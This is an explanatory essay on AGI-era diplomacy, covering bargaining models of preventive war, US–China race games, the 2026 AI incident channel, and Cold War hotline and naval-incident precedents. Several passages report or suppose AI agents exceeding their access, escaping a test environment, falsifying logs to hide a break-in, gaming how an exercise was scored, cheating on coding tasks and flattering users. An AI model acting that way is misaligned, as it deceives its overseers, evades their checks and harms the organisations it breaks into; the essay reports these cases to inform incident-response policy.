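# Diplomacy, security measures and social stability during the arrival of AGI

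## Why AGI could bring conflict abroad and unrest at home

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that does most economically or militarily valuable mental work at least as well as people. A country that got AGI before its rivals might pull far ahead of them in wealth and military strength. Foreseeing this, its rivals would have a reason to race, to bargain, or to attack while they still could. At home, AGI could do many people's jobs for less than their wages. Governments would then have to keep the peace with other states and among their own citizens at about the same time. Many ideas for doing so come from earlier periods of tension, such as the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War and the labour unrest of industrialisation.

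Definitions of AGI vary. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the US research organisation RAND, reserves the term for AI that differs sharply enough from existing systems to change what states stand to gain. *On the Geopolitics of AGI* (Mitre and Predd), also from RAND, calls the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable". If that is right, a government may have to decide whether a rival has AGI without a test that both sides accept. Superintelligence is a stronger notion than AGI, meaning AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every field.

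An arms race is a competition in which each side builds faster or less carefully because the other does. It often grows out of a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the dilemma in a 1978 article. Much of the dilemma comes from uncertainty, because a state that cannot tell whether a neighbour's new weapon is for defence or attack assumes the worst. AI may make the problem worse, according to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Progress in AI is harder for outsiders to observe than a missile stockpile because it sits in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters.

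A state launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger. Theorists of war distinguish this from a preemptive attack, in which a state strikes because going first improves its odds in a fight that either side might start. Writers on AI often call both "preemptive".

Forecasts of AGI's arrival differ by up to 28 years. In September 2025 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, predicted in the same collection that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people, unless somebody made a serious effort to prevent it. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, also in that collection, put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, between 2040 and 2055. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University Press, expected AI that exceeds human cognition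 within "the next decade or less". Mitre and Predd give no date, but argue that a government that assumes AGI won't arrive will have no ideas ready if it does. Some of the difference comes from how AGI is defined. Brundage counts only computer-based work and excludes robotics, while Kreps requires a system that reasons and plans by itself across many fields.

The risk of war may depend more on when leaders believe AGI will arrive than on when it actually does. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, is concerned with the moment when the United States or China thinks the other is close to superintelligence, whether or not it is.

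### Why a rival's growth can lead to war

War is destructive, so two states that know roughly how a war would end should both prefer to settle on those terms without fighting. If one side would win seven times in ten, a seventy–thirty split gives each side what it could expect from war, without the damage. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) found two convincing reasons why rational governments might fail to reach such a deal. The first is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to lie about it. The second is a commitment problem, in which both states would prefer some deal to war, but at least one would have an incentive to break it later. A state that is growing stronger, for example, cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength.

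Fearon modelled this with a rising state and a declining state that divide a good worth 1 in every period, forever. Each period, the rising state demands a share, and the declining state accepts or goes to war. If they fight, the winner takes the whole good in every period from then on. The rising state would win a war fought now with probability p1, and a war fought in any later period with the higher probability p2. A payoff one period away counts δ times as much as the same payoff today, with δ between 0 and 1. War reduces the declining state's payoff by c.

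The way to solve this is to start from the later periods. Once it is stronger, the rising state will ask for as much as it can get without provoking a war, which comes to p2 + c(1 − δ) each period. It can promise today to ask for less, but nobody can hold it to the promise. The most it can really offer is the whole stake for the one period before its strength arrives. The declining state compares that with fighting now, and attacks when

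δp2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)²

If the two states are evenly matched today (p1 = 0.5) and δ = 0.9, holding the whole stake for ever is worth ten periods of it. In the first case, the rising state's chance of winning will increase only to p2 = 0.55. The left side is 0.495 − 0.5 = −0.005, so the declining state does not attack, however small its losses from war would be.

If p2 is 0.9, the left side is 0.31 and the right side is 0.01c, so the formula implies that the declining state attacks at any cost below 31 periods of the stake, about three times the stake's total value. This result is absurd because the formula allows the declining state's later share to fall below zero, which is impossible. If war would cost the declining state at least one period's stake, the rising state will later demand everything. Giving in then brings the declining state the full stake for one period and nothing afterward,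 a payoff of 1. Fighting brings (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.9) − c, or 5 − c. The declining state therefore attacks if war costs it less than four periods of the stake.

The same arithmetic gives a rather abrupt threshold:

| Rising state's later chance of winning (p2) | δp2 − p1 | Declining state attacks if war costs it less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | −0.005 | never attacks |
| 0.58 | 0.022 | 2.2 periods |
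| 0.60 | 0.040 | 4 periods |
| 0.90 | 0.310 | 4 periods |

The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. If each period is about a tenth as long, so that δ is 0.99, even the small rise from 0.5 to 0.55 brings an attack, provided the war costs less than 49 of the 100 short periods that the stake is now worth. The rising state can appease its rival only with concessions made before it grows stronger, and a quick rise leaves little time to make them. If AGI does shift power in months, this is the main reason to expect it to be more dangerous than ordinary economic growth.

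In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it expects an invasion. It attacks even though both sides know the odds exactly and understand each other's motives. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies the argument to superintelligence and puts more weight on commitment problems than on private information.

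This result depends heavily on the model's assumption that the rising state has every advantage in bargaining. Since the rising state makes all the offers, it can demand concessions from its rival in return for avoiding a war, so the declining state ends up bearing much of the cost c whether it fights or not. If instead war costs both states the same and they split the savings from peace evenly, the condition becomes δp2 − p1 > c(1 − δ). The limit then drops from four periods to 3.1 at p2 = 0.9, and from four to 0.4 at p2 = 0.6. Changing the bargaining rules therefore removes most of the danger from a moderate shift in power but leaves most of the danger from a very large one.

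The model also assumes that the shift is certain and permanent. With AGI, nobody knows p2, and a lead might not last. RAND researchers use the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AGI that becomes lasting dominance. A rival that expected the lead to be temporary would have more reason to wait. The losses from a war between nuclear powers could easily exceed the limit of four periods, and Fearon's 2025 chapter in the RAND collection argues that AGI will not end this mutual vulnerability. The model leaves out less destructive options such as sabotage, and it does not include parliaments, firms or generals with their own goals.

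Other theorists have added to the list. Erik Gartzke's 1999 article *War Is in the Error Term* argues that the conditions in Fearon's account are necessary for war but not sufficient, so chance partly determines whether a given crisis ends in fighting. Slantchev (2005), in a set of lecture notes titled *The Causes of War*, counts the costs of peace as a separate cause, because years of arming against a rival can be so expensive that war seems cheaper.

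The model also suggests a role for diplomacy, because a rising state that can hand over or limit the sources of its new strength may want to do so to avoid being attacked. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way, in which a power that gained territory let the others take some too. It is much less clear whether a state could share or limit AGI as it could share territory, because software, unlike land, can be copied.

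### The US–China race as a game

Fearon's declining state can only give in or fight, but in reality the United States and China are also choosing how fast to build AGI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models that choice as a series of games. The first is a prisoner's dilemma played once, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. In this version, mutual cooperation gives the two countries the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other.

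Root then adds complications that each make the competition fiercer and less stable: "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, repeated play, and the possibility of a preemptive strike. A final extension can instead create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation, because the players also count risks that build up over time, such as misuse, AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend, or the spread of the technology to others.

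It is surprising that repetition makes things worse, because the textbook result is that players who meet repeatedly can keep each other honest by threatening to retaliate. Fearon had described a case in which this fails. Two gunslingers would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of retaliation cannot protect them, because a gunslinger who has been shot dead cannot retaliate. In his numerical example, if striking first would raise a state's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.7, no peace can enforce itself when the two sides' costs of war add up to less than 0.3 of the stake. Powell (2006) later showed that the same basic mechanism drives both this case and preventive war.

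Where exactly does cooperation become possible? Abraham and colleagues reduce the matter to one inequality. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets W and the other gets L. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost D, which stands for the danger of catastrophe. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates still has a chance x of coming first, where x is below one half. (The letters here differ from theirs, to keep them apart from Fearon's.) The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

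(0.5 − x)(W − L) > D

With x = 0.3, the gain from accelerating against a cautious rival is a fifth of the gap between first and second place. If the shared danger outweighs that gain, mutual restraint becomes stable, since neither country gains by breaking it. Because x cannot be negative, a danger greater than half the gap is always enough to make restraint stable.

Even when mutual restraint is stable, mutual acceleration is stable too. A country that thinks its rival is accelerating will face the shared risk anyway, so it may as well try to win. Restraint therefore requires each country to believe that the other is also holding back, and Abraham and colleagues conclude that this requires ways for each to check on the other. Restraint is also harder to achieve than the model suggests, because the model assumes that the two governments agree on how large the danger is. If Washington thinks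 the danger is small and Beijing thinks it is large, Washington accelerates, and Beijing's best response is to accelerate too, despite its worries.

In another version of the model, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and the countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Restraint is easier to sustain when these earnings are good and AGI is unlikely in any given round. As AGI comes closer, the earnings matter less and the inequality above matters more. Restraint therefore gets harder every year for two countries that think the prize outweighs the danger, and easier for two that think the reverse.

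Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the prize cannot outweigh the danger, at least on the racers' own premises. If states race because superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, they must accept that rivals will see the same thing and may go to war over it, and that hurried builders may lose control of what they build or of their own democracy. The race is then a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained. Fearon thought two states would hardly fail to coordinate in such a game, since talking should be enough. That seems too hopeful here. Talking is enough when both sides know which game they are in, but that depends on the size of the danger, which American and Chinese officials and the engineers who advise them have no agreed way to measure.

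### Is the danger in the waiting or in the speed?

Kreps disputes the view in the games above that acceleration is the dangerous choice. She thinks the danger lies in a "pre-AGI zone", a long period in which everyone knows that powerful AI is coming but not how far along the others are. She cites the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 as examples of states misreading each other in such periods. Reaching AGI faster would shorten this period if rivals could watch it happen. She also expects AGI itself to help, because governments could use it to simulate how the other side would respond to a blockade or sanctions. Rivals whose forecasts agree should blunder less often.

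Much depends on whether rivals can watch it happen. Kreps assumes a moderate level of transparency, with published test results, visible computing power and some disclosure about models. She admits that transparency is itself a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that opens up loses ground to one that does not, and that China might prefer secrecy. She proposes going in steps, tracking computing power and energy use and auditing hardware, without intrusive inspection.

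Brundage thinks the competition itself is the problem, and his evidence is how AI companies already behave. Two years before he wrote, firms sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had days or weeks. He doubts that better testing explains the change, because it should have left fewer known faults at release. Yet OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, and coding assistants cheated on the problems people gave them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also each stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did.

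He then extends the argument to states. Militaries that automate because their rivals do could stumble into a "flash war", in which machines on both sides escalate before any person understands what is happening, as trading programs did in the stock-market crash of 2010. A government might attack to stop a rival's project (he calls this preemptive; in Fearon's terms it is preventive). Terrorists or states might use AI for a biological or cyber attack, or people might lose control of an advanced system. The evidence is solid for firms, but the step from a hurried product launch to a hurried war is an inference. A ministry of defence has reasons for caution that a software company lacks. Its procurement is also slow, though Brundage expects competition to speed it up.

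Openness addresses only one of Fearon's two causes of war. It is a sensible remedy for private information, which is what worries Kreps, but it does nothing for the commitment problem, where the attacker already sees its rival's rise clearly. Openness might even make that attack more likely, because a government that reads its rival's test scores every month knows exactly how fast it is falling behind. In Kreps's favour, governments that know little about a rival tend to fear more than the facts justify, so seeing the rival's real progress could calm them. Openness should therefore reassure when the coming shift in power is small and alarm when it is large. Speed shortens the time available for a deal, as Brundage argues and the case of δ = 0.99 shows.

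The editors of the collection say the dispute will likely depend on whether competition destroys the transparency Kreps relies on. Evidence from the companies suggests that competition at least strains it. The two authors also assume different timelines. A murky period of 15 to 30 years before AGI would be a serious danger, so hurrying through it has some appeal, but if AGI is two years away, there is little time left to cut.

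### Disorder at home

Social stability means the absence of large-scale unrest, political violence or collapse of public institutions; it is compatible with protest. AGI could threaten it in at least three ways. The most obvious is job loss. If Brundage's forecast came true, most people who work at a computer would be competing with something cheaper and better, and few governments have plans for that, whatever employment figures show so far. Second, hurried development could cause minor accidents and a public backlash that stalls progress, as Abraham and colleagues note. The backlash could also turn on officials who had vouched for the system and make people less willing to believe later reassurances. Third, foreign governments could exploit both grievances. Fearon (2025) expects AGI to make mass subversion feasible even for small groups, and Brundage describes personalised propaganda with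 faked video. A campaign aimed at people who had lost their jobs could draw largely on real grievances. Domestic order and international order also depend on each other. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that people will keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI only if relations between states are stable enough for them to build the institutions this requires.

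### What a historical analogy can prove

Nobody has lived through the arrival of AGI, so people argue from past cases that seem similar. A single case can disprove a claim that something never happens. If two hostile powers once agreed to let inspectors in, then hostile powers can do so. A case can also show how one event led to another, so that people know what to look for now. But past cases cannot establish how likely an outcome is, because there are few of them, people remember the dramatic ones, and a peace that held by luck looks planned in hindsight.

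The mechanism can be hard to establish even in the case it comes from. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian military power, which seems to fit the preventive argument. The historian A. J. P. Taylor went further and held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Fearon concludes only that fear of Russia's growth made the Germans more willing to risk a war, not that it caused the war alone, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. He similarly questions whether the advantage of striking first caused the war, since the same leaders had the same weapons before July and stayed at peace. A cause that was present throughout the peace cannot explain the war by itself, and the same check applies to confident parallels with AI.

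AGI may lack the features that helped contain the nuclear arms race. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, an essay from an Australian think tank, argues that the world survived that race because nuclear weapons made war irrational, and that AGI has no such safeguard. Kreps makes a related point about treaties, which is that inspectors cannot count code as they could count nuclear hardware. These points don't rule out an agreement on AI, but anyone who proposes one on the nuclear model has to say what would replace the missing feature, such as counting chips instead of warheads.

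An analogy can also fit well without settling the dispute. Kreps concludes from the early Cold War that uncertainty breeds crises, and wants to get through the uncertain period faster. Brundage concludes from the same decades that the superpowers needed a long time to work out deterrence, open channels to each other and learn the habits that kept them out of war, and he fears that AI will change the balance of power within weeks or months. Both readings are reasonable. Choosing between them requires knowing how quickly AI will shift power between states, and the history of nuclear weapons provides no evidence about that.

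## The US–China incident channel and the Cold War hotline

A government that misreads a rival may start a crisis that neither wanted. The least demanding protection is a confidence-building measure, a limited step such as a hotline or advance notice that lowers this risk without limiting weapons. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create one for AI, a channel on which each could tell the other about a dangerous incident. Some people likened it to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

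### From Lima to Shenzhen

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included the agreement in its written account of the meeting. The agreement required little of either country, since neither had announced any plan to let a machine decide. Officials from the two countries had held one round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but they did not hold a second before Biden left office.

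Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. In the *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Wang listed areas for more exchange, from military relations to tourism, but the list did not include AI. Four days later, a ministry spokesman said in reply to a question that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Each side could suspect the other's motives for talking. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026), for example, attributed Washington's interest to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand in AI.

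Economic officials negotiated the details in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit in September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent concentrated on the incident channel. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Before the summit, Trump promised that AI would be a big topic but added that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). At the White House, Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control.

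The two governments then published separate texts. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American one, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one in full.

| Point | White House fact sheet | Chinese list of results |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
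| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Vocabulary | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Nothing on this |
| Meaning of "incident" | Nothing on this | Nothing on this |

The difference in names could affect whether accidents are reported. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and his government uses the term for all AI. But an American official who didn't want to report an accident could read "SI incidents" in the usual, stricter sense of superintelligence and argue that the channel didn't cover anything yet, an argument the Chinese wording doesn't allow.

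In a paragraph outside the Chinese text's numbered list, the two militaries also promise a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments promised to speed up this work. The two countries would then have one line for AI incidents and another between their armed forces. Either could apply if an AI agent strayed into a military network, so officials would need to know beforehand which one to use.

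On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also mentioned the alert channel but, as the US government-funded broadcaster VOA pointed out, did not say whether it was operational. Six days later Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips.

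Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", the general label for their relationship. Trump told reporters that both men thought at least minimal safeguards were a good thing. Asked what those would be, he said they hadn't discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz, in *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The reports from Shenzhen describe a conversation between leaders, not a working session of technical staff. As of late November, a fourth meeting was still to come, at the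 G20 summit in Miami in December.

### The pledge on human control

A day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human control of military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports two descriptions he gave of the agreement. In one, humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

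These are very different promises. Warships of both navies carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. If the software counts as AI, the broad version would forbid automatic fire, while the narrow version would allow it. The narrow version would also allow an AI system to choose every target in a campaign once a general had approved it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, another Czech report, also raises the question of whether approval of a whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each strike.

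No written statement issued after the talks included the understanding, according to VOA. The Chinese account included Xi's general call for human control of AI but, as Centrum.cz observes, no limits on military systems. Neither government had explained how the arrangement would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The pledge covers many more weapons than the one made in Lima but has much less formal backing.

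Even a clear rule might be hard to keep in wartime. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so it can decide faster than its enemies. He expects commanders under pressure to rely on the AI's recommendations unless there is a list of decisions reserved for people. An officer with four seconds to approve a strike would have little control over the decision while still being "involved" in it.

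### Why the channel was wanted

In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out multi-step tasks by itself. The agents in the break-in were taking part in a safety exercise and tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, according to VOA. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

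Two details of the Hugging Face case matter for diplomacy. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It therefore could not have warned anyone for nine days after the attack began. METR, a research organisation that investigated the break-in, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the exercise was being scored. A victim who saw hundreds of coordinated intruders covering their tracks would have suspected a hostile intelligence service well before considering that explanation.

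The first victim was in the same country as the agents' developer, and the Australian portal belonged to an ally. A similar accident between the United States and China could go much worse. The two countries' presidents had agreed to the talks in May, before the break-ins, but the United States proposed an alert system in September, after them. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel.

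### What a working channel needs

Before they could warn each other, both governments would need to make their main AI companies report serious incidents to them, as Triolo told VOA. Both countries already have some reporting rules. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It counts a loss of control only when the model causes death or injury, and ordinary reports go to the state's emergency office, which has no channel to Beijing. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give operators of critical networks one hour to report a serious cyber incident, and most other operators four. But the duty falls on whoever runs the damaged network, so Beijing could go days without learning that a Chinese AI agent was inside an American hospital's network.

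The two governments also need a threshold for sending alerts, and they have not published one. Triolo's trigger of unauthorised access would have covered the Hugging Face break-in if the platform had been Chinese. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, which would probably have excluded the break-in. A low threshold produces many alerts, each of which embarrasses the sender, but if the threshold is high, the first alert may concern a disaster that the other side has already blamed on an enemy. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes research accidents from deliberate attacks that use AI. The distinction helps a government choose a response, but the victim usually cannot tell at first which it is facing.

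Someone has to answer messages sent through the channel, and Triolo expects this to require dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. Neither September text includes the name of an office or duty officer.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because to explain an accident, a government would have to admit that one of its companies has an agent that can break into a certain kind of network. It might also have to reveal the software flaw that the agent used, which the other side's hackers could then use elsewhere. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods depends on how it protects such information. It could help to agree in advance on a form that covers the affected addresses and how to stop the agent, but not the model's design. Neither government has published such a form.

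Finally, both sides need to know what follows an alert, including whether the sender must shut the agent down and whether the victim may retaliate in the meantime. One article of the 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents set a rule of this kind. Each side promised to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of war, and to make every effort to render its own weapon harmless. The 2026 texts lack both the threshold for notification and the duty to act that this article contained.

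### From a hospital to a call

Chan's example of a serious incident is an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. Suppose an American company is testing an agent on computer-security tasks, and the agent escapes its test environment and reaches the network of a hospital in Chengdu. The hospital's patient records stop loading, and surgeons postpone operations.

The hospital reports the failure within hours. Chinese investigators trace the traffic to rented servers in the United States, which is equally consistent with an accident and an American intelligence operation. The company notices nothing, because the agent has falsified its logs. If the company is as slow as OpenAI was in July, it finds out on the ninth day. Under California's rule it then has one day to report if lives are at risk and 15 days if they are not, though it may have no duty to report if nobody is hurt. The first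 American official hears about the failure between the tenth day and the twenty-fourth. Washington still has to decide whether to tell Beijing, which has had all that time to reach its own conclusion.

The victim should therefore make the first call, and use it to ask for information. On Monday afternoon a Chinese duty officer sends the server addresses, the times and a sample of the agent's code, and asks whether any American company recognises them. Her counterpart in Washington has a list of the companies that run agents this capable, and tells them all to check. By Tuesday one of them has found the agent and stopped it. Washington replies with instructions for removing what the agent left behind, but withholds details of the model. China has promised to wait 48 hours for such a reply before it accuses or retaliates. If the agent had reached a network connected to nuclear command, both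 duty officers would have woken their leaders at once, as Sisson recommended in comments to VOA.

Most of this is imaginary. In November 2026 the hospital would have had a duty to report, and the company might eventually have noticed. Neither government had published anything that mentioned the list of companies, the duty officers or the 48 hours.

### The 1963 hotline

The most famous precedent was the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters took up to twelve hours to reach President Kennedy, and Khrushchev announced his final offer over public radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum on a direct link, which opened that August. The link, often called the "red telephone", was a pair of teleprinters connected by a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with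 a radio circuit in reserve. Each leader wrote in his own language. Typed messages gave translators time and made careless phrasing less likely. Operators on both sides sent test messages around the clock so they would know at once if the line failed.

The hotline's first serious use came in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* by mistake, the United States sent carrier aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were going to help the ship, not to join the war. An AI alert would similarly have to explain an alarming movement before the other side drew its own conclusions. Two days later Kosygin also used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance, and Johnson moved his fleet closer to Syria.

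The hotline can also carry false claims. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, Leonid Brezhnev used it to tell President Carter that the Afghan government had invited them. Carter said publicly that this was false.

The comparison between the hotline and an AI incident channel is strongest on speed and upkeep, because people are more likely to trust a line in an emergency if they test it every hour. It is weaker on what leaders would know. Johnson knew where his aircraft were going because he commanded them, but an American president in 2026 might learn from Beijing that an American AI agent had escaped control, and would then have to ask a private company whether it was true.

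### Incidents at sea

Collisions between warships make a closer parallel, because they were accidents that could be mistaken for attacks. In the 1960s American and Soviet ships shadowed each other, cut across each other's bows and aimed guns at each other. The American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days in May 1967. In 1972 John Warner, the US Navy Secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea agreement. It barred ships from simulating attacks by aiming weapons at passing ships and from blinding their bridge crews with searchlights, and it required a few days' warning of dangerous exercises. It did not limit what ships either navy could build or where on the high seas they could sail, and it set no minimum distance between them. The navies exchanged information about incidents through their attachés, and officers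 from both sides met each year to review complaints.

Serious incidents are usually said to have fallen from more than a hundred a year in the late 1960s to about forty a year by the early 1980s. These figures are rough, because the navies did the counting and decided what was serious. The rules themselves probably prevented some collisions. Warmer relations might explain a fall in the 1970s, but by the early 1980s relations were at their worst for twenty years and the Soviet fleet was larger than before.

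The September agreement provides a forum for talks but sets no rules of conduct. One simple rule could be for companies to put a hidden label in the traffic of agents they are testing, so that a foreign victim could identify a stray one, much as a flag identifies a warship. The AI Dialogue could also adopt the annual review. Experts told VOA that a first exchange of information about recent incidents would be enough to make the November talks worthwhile.

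Incidents caused by AI agents differ from those between Cold War navies in two ways. First, a Soviet captain who rammed an American destroyer could be identified, and his admiral could punish him. An AI agent may leave no sign of its origin, and a company, not a navy, is responsible for it. Second, the navies shared an interest in getting their crews home alive, but an AI company has a similar interest in protecting a foreign hospital from its agents only if its government makes it pay for the damage.

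### When China did not pick up

American officials have had trouble reaching their Chinese counterparts by phone before. On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island with 24 people aboard. For hours, nobody took calls from the US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, even though he was a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers personally. A hotline had linked the two presidents since 1998, but the defence ministries had no direct telephone link until 2008.

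Even with that link in place, communication failed again. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a secure call with his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China refused. Its defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for talks. Beijing had already suspended several military dialogues in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

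The equipment worked, but Chinese officials may not have answered because they needed approval from the top before they could say anything, and silence was safer for them. Another explanation is that Beijing treats contact as a reward for good behaviour and withholds it to show anger. Many American analysts add that Chinese commanders see some advantage in uncertainty, because a reliable hotline would make it safer for American planes to fly near China's coast. Named staff with permission to answer would solve the first problem, but the other two are matters of policy that better contact arrangements can't fix.

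An AI channel might fare better because either country could be the victim. The United States flies surveillance missions near China, but China flies no equivalent missions near California, so Beijing gained less from making these flights safe. AI agents can stray into either country's systems, and if one took a Chinese hospital offline, the ministry responsible would have its own reasons to call. The real test would be an accident during a confrontation over Taiwan, when answering a call might look like weakness.

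### Does talk without limits change anything?

There is a strong case that it doesn't. Bessent said that US–China competition in AI would continue regardless of the human-control pledge. According to VOA, Trump opposes any rules that would "control or stifle" the technology. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, insists that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree to, because China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up. An incident channel, like other forms of openness, does nothing about Fearon's commitment problem.

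The reply is that AI accidents could cause the kind of crisis that begins with a misunderstanding. McGuire himself says that dialogue could work as a confidence-building measure. But a message that is easy to send may not clear up a misunderstanding, because an attacker could send it too. A state that hacked a hospital on purpose could call and blame a rogue AI agent.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the victim thinks at first that a break-in is 80 per cent likely to be deliberate, and that a state whose agent got loose by accident always calls to say so. Let q be the chance that a deliberate attacker makes the same call. After a call, the probability of a deliberate attack is

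0.8q / (0.8q + 0.2)

If every attacker would lie, q is 1 and the probability that the attack was deliberate stays at 80 per cent, so the victim learns nothing from the call. If one attacker in four would lie, it falls to 50 per cent, and if one in twenty would, to about 17 per cent. The line is the same in all three cases, but attackers lose more by lying on it when fewer of them would lie. A caller who must stop the agent, hand over its logs and help repair the damage gives up much of what a deliberate attack was meant to achieve.

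Silence is also dangerous, because a victim who expects an alert within a day and doesn't get one may take the silence as proof of guilt. The calculation assumes that an innocent state always calls, but a government can't call about an accident that its companies haven't found. Without domestic reporting, a channel could therefore leave the victim more suspicious than if it had never expected a call.

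So the objection is right about the race but too sweeping about accidents. The naval agreement put no limits on either navy's ships, but it probably prevented collisions because it bound captains to rules, and each side could see whether the other followed them. An equivalent for AI would leave both countries free to build what they like, but it would require the US government to take logs from an American company and send some of them to Beijing, and the Chinese government to do the same in return. Those logs would reveal part of what gives the US its lead, which American officials say they want to protect.

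## Chip export controls, supplier clubs and the proposed AI cartel

The American lead in AI depends heavily on chips. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised processors working together for weeks, and only a few companies can make them. Nvidia, in California, designs most of them. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them with machines that print circuits using extreme ultraviolet light, and a Dutch company, ASML, builds all of those machines. A government that can block sales by any of these companies can hold back every buyer who depends on that company.

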